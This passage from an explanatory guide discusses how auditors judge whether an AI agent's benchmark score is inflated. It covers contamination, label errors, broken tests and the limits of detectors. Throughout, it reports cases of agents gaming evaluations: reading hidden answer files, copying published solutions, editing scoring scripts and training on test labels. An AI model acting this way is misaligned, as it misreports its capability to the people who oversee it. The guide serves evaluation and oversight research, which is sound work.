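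Training on leaked questions can also improve a model's answers to other questions, and how much it does so depends on the training method. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that larger models memorise more when they learn by imitating example answers, but generalise more from the leaked material when they learn by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The scores of two models with the same overlap between training data and test questions can therefore be misleading to different degrees.

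*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary training measurements don't help, because the training loss falls and benchmark accuracy rises just as they would with real learning. It recommends measurements from outside the training process. These include withheld variants of a benchmark, test sets made after the training data were collected, and membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it has seen a particular example. The organisers of PostTrainBench could score each model on new questions in the same format.

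The leak may also predate the agent's run. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of base models. An agent that starts from a contaminated base model could follow every rule and still submit a contaminated model.

Its researchers also look for leaks by checking whether a model states rules from a hidden test that neither its instructions nor its tools have revealed. In a task on musical harmony, they asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, and it included four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the instructions don't mention. This suggests that the model had seen the test, but singers' ranges are also textbook knowledge, so an arbitrary number or file name would be stronger evidence. An automatic judge counted the matches, so the totals also depend on its accuracy.

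### Available, used and rewarded

Much of this evidence shows only that an agent could have cheated. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, separate three claims: that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that it made the score misleading. Their cases show why each claim needs its own evidence:

| What happened | Shortcut available? | Agent used it? | Misleading score? |
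|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results for a database program were in a readable folder, but the agent wrote a real program | Yes | No | No |
| An agent read a hidden file but didn't use it in its submission | Yes | Read it only | No |
| An agent submitted a published solution to a search problem and got full marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent submitted an empty summary and got full marks | Yes, through a faulty scorer | No | Yes |

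An access record can show that an agent read the hidden file, but not whether it based its submission on it. An auditor who looks only for bad behaviour would miss the empty summary, because the agent in that case did nothing to exploit the scorer.

Shao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forbidden edits. Such an edit always breaks the rules, but they count the score as misleading only if undoing the edit would lower it. By this test, Gemini's edit to a script in EvilGenie did not inflate its score.

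Shao and colleagues built HackDetect to check runs at scale. It uses GPT-5.5 as a judge, which examines one suspicious event at a time. Before calling a score misleading, the judge must cite the parts of the task, trajectory, submission and score record that support each claim. A program then checks that the cited records exist.

One audit covered 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. Its summary reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work. This figure counts the 24 of 36 tasks that had a shortcut available, and several agents completed those tasks honestly. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions, a similar figure of 67.0% does refer to misleading scores, but it covers only the 494 successful attempts out of 960. In most of the misleading attempts, the agent found the scientific paper behind the question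 and copied its solution. Searching for a paper is an ordinary research step, but the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could work out the answer itself.

A test of HackDetect on 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science trajectories gives another example of the base-rate problem. HackDetect flagged 29 of 38 copied solutions and 2 of 12 honest ones (the other three trajectories fell outside the test). About 94% of its flags were right, but most of the sample was copied. At the same error rates, in 1,000 runs with 50 copied solutions, it would flag 38 of those and about 158 honest runs, so only 19% of its flags would be right. Twelve honest solutions are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, but the 94% figure clearly doesn't apply to a set of mostly honest runs.

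Reading the submitted code isn't always enough either. In one constructed test, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. When the submitted method considered only earlier variables as possible causes, its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. This restriction looks like a reasonable modelling choice, and only someone who knows how the data were generated would recognise the shortcut. Shuffling the order of the variables before the test removes the shortcut.

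The difference between scores with and without a shortcut measures its effect. Shao and colleagues found differences of 0.45 to 1.00 in five cases, but these were severe examples, not a representative sample. For Frontier Science, the reported difference of 0.447 equals the average score of attempts that closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average of the remaining attempts (0.403). Part of that difference could come from how hard the questions were, unless both groups faced the same mix of questions.

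*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, giving an agent either a correct piece of information or a matched incorrect one and checking whether the score follows the correct value. An auditor could adapt this method to a suspicious run by changing some of the visible labels and rerunning the submitted program. If its predictions change to match the false labels, the program is copying or training on them.

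### Correct rules that give wrong labels

A detector can apply its rule exactly as written and still give a misleading label. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested this with school arithmetic problems and a calculator that, unknown to the agents, gave a wrong result in about 15% of calls. One detector was supposed to show whether an agent had checked a result, so it looked for a calculation repeated in a later step.

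In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent used 6 instead and got the problem right, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The detector recorded no check, which was correct under its rule but did not show that the agent had replaced the faulty result. In other runs, agents got stuck in a loop and repeated the same calculation, and the detector counted the repeats as checking.

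A human reviewer agreed with this detector on 67 of 81 trajectories, or 83%. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%, because the reviewer found no check in 75 of the 81. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had recorded a check that the reviewer did not accept.

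Two more reviewers, who couldn't see the automatic labels, read 40 randomly chosen trajectories. They agreed with each other no better on whether the agent had checked a result, with a kappa of 0.29. A better detector can't fix this if people don't agree on what counts as a check. Auditors have the same difficulty when they ask whether an agent cheated. Reviewers are more likely to agree on a narrower question, such as whether the program that trained the submitted model read the test labels.

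Results can also change when only the detector changes. Adeniji and colleagues revised another detector, which tracked whether a wrong calculator result affected later steps, and reran it on the same trajectories. For one model, the number of cases the detector couldn't decide fell from 56 of 155 to 6. An auditor who compares cheating rates from two periods should therefore run the same version of the detector on both sets of trajectories.

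Results can vary between identical runs. When Adeniji and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, twice on 432 questions under identical conditions, 34 answers changed between right and wrong. If an auditor removes a suspected shortcut and has the agent repeat its work, one lower score could be chance, so the agent needs several runs both with and without the shortcut.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with its evidence and any correction by a human reviewer, and recording whether the detector's question applied to the run and whether the run was cut short. If an auditor flags a run for training on test labels, the record should include the line of code that loaded those labels and show whether that program produced the submitted model.

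## When the reference evaluation is itself wrong

An auditor who investigates a gap usually takes the reference score as correct. But the people who build reference evaluations also make mistakes. They mislabel examples, write tests that are too strict, or collect data that differ from what they intended. Some of these faults hide an inflated score, and others make an honest score look inflated:

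| Fault in the reference evaluation | Likely mistake by the auditor |
|---|---|
| It contains the same shortcut as the visible set | Misses inflation |
| Its items were in the model's training data | Misses inflation |
| Its metric or tests give credit for wrong behaviour | Misses inflation |
| Some of its labels are wrong | Suspects honest work |
| Its examples are harder than the visible ones | Suspects honest work |
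| Its tests reject valid solutions | Suspects honest work |

### Shared shortcuts and scoring rules

Consider again the disease model that relies partly on a mark from one hospital's scanner. Let $q$ be the share of images in which the mark points to the right answer, $a_s$ the model's accuracy on those images and $a_0$ its accuracy on the rest. Its score is $q a_s + (1-q) a_0$, so the gap between the visible set and the reference set is

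$$(q_{\text{visible}} - q_{\text{reference}})(a_s - a_0).$$

If the mark is equally common in both sets, the gap is zero no matter how much the model depends on the mark. With $q = 0.9$, $a_s = 0.95$ and $a_0 = 0.60$, the model scores 0.915 on the visible set and on any number of new images from the same hospital. It scores 0.60 at a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark. If the reference set takes half its images from each hospital, the model scores 0.76 on it, so the measured drop is only half the drop at the second hospital.

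A poor metric can have the same effect. If 95% of patients are healthy, a program that labels every patient healthy never finds a sick one, but its accuracy is 0.95 on the visible set and on fresh data from any hospital with the same mix of patients. The reference score therefore matches the reported one.

In software benchmarks, weak tests are the equivalent of a poor metric. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source Python programs, and hidden tests decide whether each fix works. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the fixes of one early agent that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had screened. Of these accepted fixes, 12.5% were wrong and another 9.8% were incomplete, so more than a fifth didn't solve the problem. The researchers also looked for problem descriptions that gave away the solution. They considered 55% of the accepted fixes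 suspicious for one of these reasons, and removing them cut the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 10.0%. The 10.0% figure is probably too low, because the agent might have solved some of the problems without the giveaway.

A reference evaluation can miss cheating even when the agent has no access to it. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that 38 of 505 confirmed exploits also passed a held-out rerun.

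### Reference items in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured how many test questions had leaked into four open base models, the kind an agent might receive to train. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after answering. Sometimes the model went on to write other questions from the same test, in their original order. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the output matched its full text, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the input.

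Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems along with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelled word from one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. If an agent trained the ERNIE model honestly and reported its HumanEval score, a clean rerun on the same problems would confirm it.

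To estimate the effect, the researchers recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. But this correction assumes the model would have failed every leaked item, so the corrected score is a lower limit on its ability. For example, ERNIE solved all six HumanEval problems that had not leaked, but its score fell from 100% to 3.66% because all the others were marked wrong.

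The GSM8K figures imply that ERNIE answered 92% of the leaked items correctly and 86% of the others. The high score on the others may mean that ERNIE is good at school mathematics, or that it memorised more items than a strict match can detect. The correction can't distinguish between these explanations, so an auditor would need to test ERNIE on new questions.

A contaminated model can also look clean until someone trains it further. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* tested this with four small models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens (fragments of words), once with clean text and once with test questions mixed in. The contaminated version saw five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and of MBPP, another programming benchmark, within the first 2 billion tokens. Its scores jumped at first, but by the end of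 the 25 billion tokens it did about as well as the clean version.

The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' ordinary training questions, which contained no test items. The contaminated version scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every comparison, and the largest difference was about 4 points.

An auditor couldn't remove the effect of contamination here by subtracting the base model's score, because that score showed almost no advantage from contamination and later training brought that advantage back. An agent that followed every rule could therefore report an improvement that came partly from memorization.

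The effect is small relative to the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at an accuracy near 0.6, a difference of 2 points between two models is about one standard error. The published error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The better evidence is that most of the comparisons show a difference in the same direction, though models trained from the same contaminated text aren't fully independent.

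Hiding part of a leaked benchmark may not reveal the leak either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares exact copies of test items with soft contamination, meaning training examples that resemble test items in content without copying their wording. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, at the higher of two training settings. "Seen" items are those whose copies or close relatives were in the contaminated training data:

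| Training data | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Soft contamination | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| Exact copies | 99.2% | 65.6% |

With exact copies, the model scored 34 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones, a gap an auditor would notice. With soft contamination, the gap was only 5 points, because accuracy on the unseen items also rose by 10 points over clean training. At the lower setting, soft contamination didn't raise accuracy on the seen items.

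The improvement on unseen items is real in the sense that those questions and close variants of them were new to the model. But it may not extend beyond that style of question. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reasons better in general needs a benchmark from a different source.

### Wrong labels

Faulty labels usually make an honest model look worse than it is. Consider a task with two classes, a model with true accuracy $a$, and a reference set in which a random share $r$ of the labels is wrong. The model matches the given label when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is therefore

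$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $r = 0.06$, the observed accuracy is $0.893 + 0.003 = 0.896$. If the visible labels are clean, the agent correctly reports 0.95 and the audit finds a false gap of 0.054. In general the false gap is $r(2a-1)$, so it is largest for the most accurate models. With many classes, a wrong prediction rarely matches a wrong label, and the observed accuracy is close to $a(1-r)$.

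If both sets have the same share of random label errors, the model scores about 0.896 on each and the false gap disappears. If only the visible labels contain errors, an honest agent reports 0.896 and the reference gives 0.95, so the gap reverses sign to −0.054. Noise in the visible set could therefore cancel 5 points of real inflation.

These calculations assume that the errors are random. Labelling errors often follow a pattern, and a model can learn the pattern from its training data. Suppose the people who labelled a set of medical images consistently marked one mild form of a disease as healthy, and this affects 6% of images. One model learns to do the same. It agrees with the given labels on all of these images, and it is right on 95% of the rest. Another model is right on 95% of all images, including the mild cases:

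| Model | True accuracy | Accuracy on the given labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the labelling error | 0.893 | 0.953 |
| Did not learn it | 0.950 | 0.896 |

The faulty labels reverse the ranking. An audit that uses labels from the same people won't detect the problem, because the model that learned the error scores 0.953 on any set they labelled. Random errors lower the scores of good models, but they don't raise the score of a model that makes a particular mistake.

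In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how common label errors are in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. The researchers flagged examples whose given label looked unlikely compared with another one, and showed them to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

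By this test, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was 5.8% of the 50,000 validation images. These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged examples. But an auditor shouldn't use 5.8% as $r$ in the formula, because the workers agreed on a single different label for only about half of the faulty ImageNet images. The rest showed two valid categories or none, or the workers couldn't agree on a label.

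Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the faulty labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled images became 6% more common, the small model ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Their results suggest that the invented example above could happen with real data, though it exaggerates the effect at ImageNet's error rate.

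Harder questions have had more errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The reviewers accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. With the revisions, the accuracy of eight language models rose by an average of 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. Those faults could have made an honest model look much worse than it was.

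### Harder data than intended

A reference set can have perfect labels and still give a misleading gap if its examples are harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found this difficult to avoid when they built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and gave workers the same labelling instructions. Every model they tested still did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

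They divided the difference into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the distribution it came from, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be their new counterparts. If $L$ is a model's error rate, then

$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_{S'} - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_D - L_S).$$

The first bracket is sampling error in the new set, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is the adaptivity gap. Sampling error was too small to matter, since the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and the 95% interval was about one percentage point either way.

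To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research. Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if years of tuning on the original test set had caused the drop. Each extra point on the original set went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their new ImageNet images, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels, so the models had mostly been failing on slightly harder images.

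An auditor who had treated the new ImageNet set as equivalent would have found a gap of roughly 11 to 14 points for every honest model. The same data suggest a better comparison. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a model that scores 80% on the original ImageNet set should score

$$1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$$

on the new one. An agent whose model scored 68% would have an ordinary result despite its gap of 12 points, but a score of 60% would need an explanation.

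Subtracting the gap of a single baseline would have been less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and a much simpler method lost 12.5. If an auditor had used the simple method to correct a leading model's score, nearly 10 points of inflation could have gone unnoticed. The baseline should have about the same accuracy as the model being audited. For most tasks, though, the auditor won't have dozens of public models to fit a line to.

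### Hidden tests that reject correct work

In software tasks, false accusations usually come from tests that require something the instructions don't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

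In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would crash before the tests began. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

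OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. There may be more among the 362 problems it didn't audit. But the 59.4% rate among the audited problems doesn't apply to the rest, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed.

Overly strict tests can also favor a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning the version of the program that introduced this parameter. A model without that memory would probably fail, and the reference score would make it look less capable than the contaminated one.

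OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later found similar faults in it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected these tasks in detail, and researchers who read the agents' findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

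Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak, so incomplete work can pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. That leaves roughly 23 to 25% of tasks with faults that mostly penalise valid work. If no model could pass those tasks, no score could exceed about 77%. The best model reached 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required, by remembering the original code, or because the tasks were less broken than the reviewers thought.

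Strict and weak tests can offset each other. If the tests accept a share $s$ of correct solutions and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the observed success rate is

$$as + (1-a)f.$$

Label errors are the special case in which $s = 1-r$ and $f = r$. Suppose an agent really solves 60% of tasks, and the tests accept 84% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The observed rate is 58.4%, close to the true rate, but about one in seven passing solutions is wrong, so the tests are a poor guide to any single result.

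A grader for a machine learning task can also be too strict. For example, it might reject a good model's predictions because the prediction file lacks a column name that the instructions never mentioned.

### Relabelling a sample

If an auditor suspects faulty labels, the check that takes the least work is to review only the examples that the agent's model appears to get wrong. This check is biased because it can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked correct. In the medical example, the predictions of the model that had learned the labelling error matched every faulty label. Reviewing its apparent mistakes would leave its score at 0.953, although its true accuracy is 0.893.

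A random sample avoids this bias. Suppose an auditor has experts relabel 300 of the 5,000 reference images and finds that 18 of the original labels were wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3.3% to 8.7%. If the errors are random, the auditor can reverse the formula for observed accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - r}{1 - 2r}.$$

An observed accuracy of 0.896 then becomes 0.95, but the uncertainty in $r$ alone gives a range of 0.92 to 0.98. That range is too wide for an audit with a tolerance of 0.02. To narrow it to 0.01 either way, the experts would have to relabel about 2,200 images. If the errors follow a pattern, the formula doesn't apply, and the auditor should score the model directly on the relabelled sample.

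The flagging method of Northcutt and colleagues finds errors more efficiently. About half of the flagged examples proved to be faulty, and the method often reduced the number of examples that people had to check by as much as 90%. But it provides only a minimum error rate, and it may miss errors that the flagging model has learned. Northcutt and colleagues also found that some of the corrected labels were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

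Reviewers should also judge an example before they see the result from a model or an automatic check. OpenAI's engineers read the description, tests and reference solution of each SWE-bench Pro task before they used the automatic analysis.

### Scoring solutions of known quality

An auditor can also test the reference with solutions of known quality. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which makes machine learning tasks harder by planting bugs, lists two scores, "clean" and "oracle", for competitions from MLE-bench. In 20 of these competitions, the two scores differ by at most 0.007%. This agreement suggests that the scoring is repeatable, but not that the data are sound. In one of the 20, the contest on requests for free pizza, the scores are identical even though a field in the data gives away the answer.

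A single known-good solution is also a weak test of whether a grader is too strict. In SWE-bench, the developers who fixed the original bug usually wrote the tests along with the fix, so their solution passes. For example, a test that required the function name `get_annotation` didn't reject their solution because they had chosen that name. To detect overly strict tests, the auditor needs several correct solutions by people who haven't seen the tests. For a machine learning task, these might be sound models that different engineers built with different software.

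Known-bad solutions should each contain a fault that the reference is supposed to expose. In the hospital example, the auditor could train a model on images with the lungs covered, so that it can learn only from the background. If the model scores well above chance on the reference set, the set probably contains the same shortcut. This check only covers shortcuts the auditor has thought of. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut in the lung area, such as a tube that doctors insert only after diagnosis.

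### Using several references

Two reference sets help most when they have different weaknesses. Images from another hospital can expose the scanner mark, and can also expose a labelling error if different doctors labelled them. If the scores differ, the auditor knows that the sets differ somehow, but not which score to trust.

Public benchmarks built by different people may still fail at the same time, because model developers collect training data from many of the same websites. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the developers' own training data contained material related to test questions for 22 of the 30 benchmarks they checked.

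Another option is to change the original tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of two agents on 89 programming tasks and on edited versions with different requirements or starting code. The success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The agents may have done worse because they had learned the original tasks, but the edits may also have made the tasks harder. Checking this would require comparing scores on both versions from an agent, or from people, who had seen neither.

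### Replacing the reference over time

New items reduce contamination and the loss of reliability that comes with repeated use. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found that all of QuixBugs, an old collection of small faulty programs, had leaked into training data, along with 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified. It found no leaked items in LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems, though those problems may have leaked since.

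Replacing a faulty evaluation also introduces new mistakes. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench had faulty tests, moved to SWE-bench Pro because Verified had faulty tests and leaked answers, and then found that about 30% of Pro was broken. Each replacement makes new results incomparable with earlier ones, which is why Chan and colleagues postponed their repairs to MLE-bench. An auditor can restore some comparability by scoring the same fixed models on the old and new sets, as Recht and colleagues did. The models should vary in accuracy, because the difference in scores between the sets may depend on how good a model is.

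### Reporting doubts about the reference

The usual confidence interval covers only sampling error, so an auditor should report doubts about the reference separately. Suppose an agent reports an accuracy of 0.90, the reference score is 0.86, and a review suggests that up to 3% of the reference labels are wrong, without showing which ones. If every wrong label penalised a correct answer, the true accuracy on the reference set would be 0.89. If every one rewarded a wrong answer, it would be 0.83. The gap could therefore be from 0.01 to 0.07, before allowing for sampling error. With a tolerance of 0.02, the auditor should return "cannot tell", although the same scores on 5,000 reference examples with perfect labels would have justified "inflated".

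The range can be much wider when experts don't agree on the answers. In Humanity's Last Exam, the 689 uncertain questions are 28% of the total. Counting all of a model's answers to them as right instead of wrong would raise its score by 28 points. Leaving them out gives a more precise score, but it covers only the questions whose answers the reviewers could settle.

Sometimes the reference is too weak to support an estimate of how much a shortcut inflated a score. Shao and colleagues calculate the inflation only when they have a defensible score without the shortcut for comparison. Without one, an auditor can still report, for example, that the agent trained on the test labels, and show the code that did it, but should not give a figure for the inflation.
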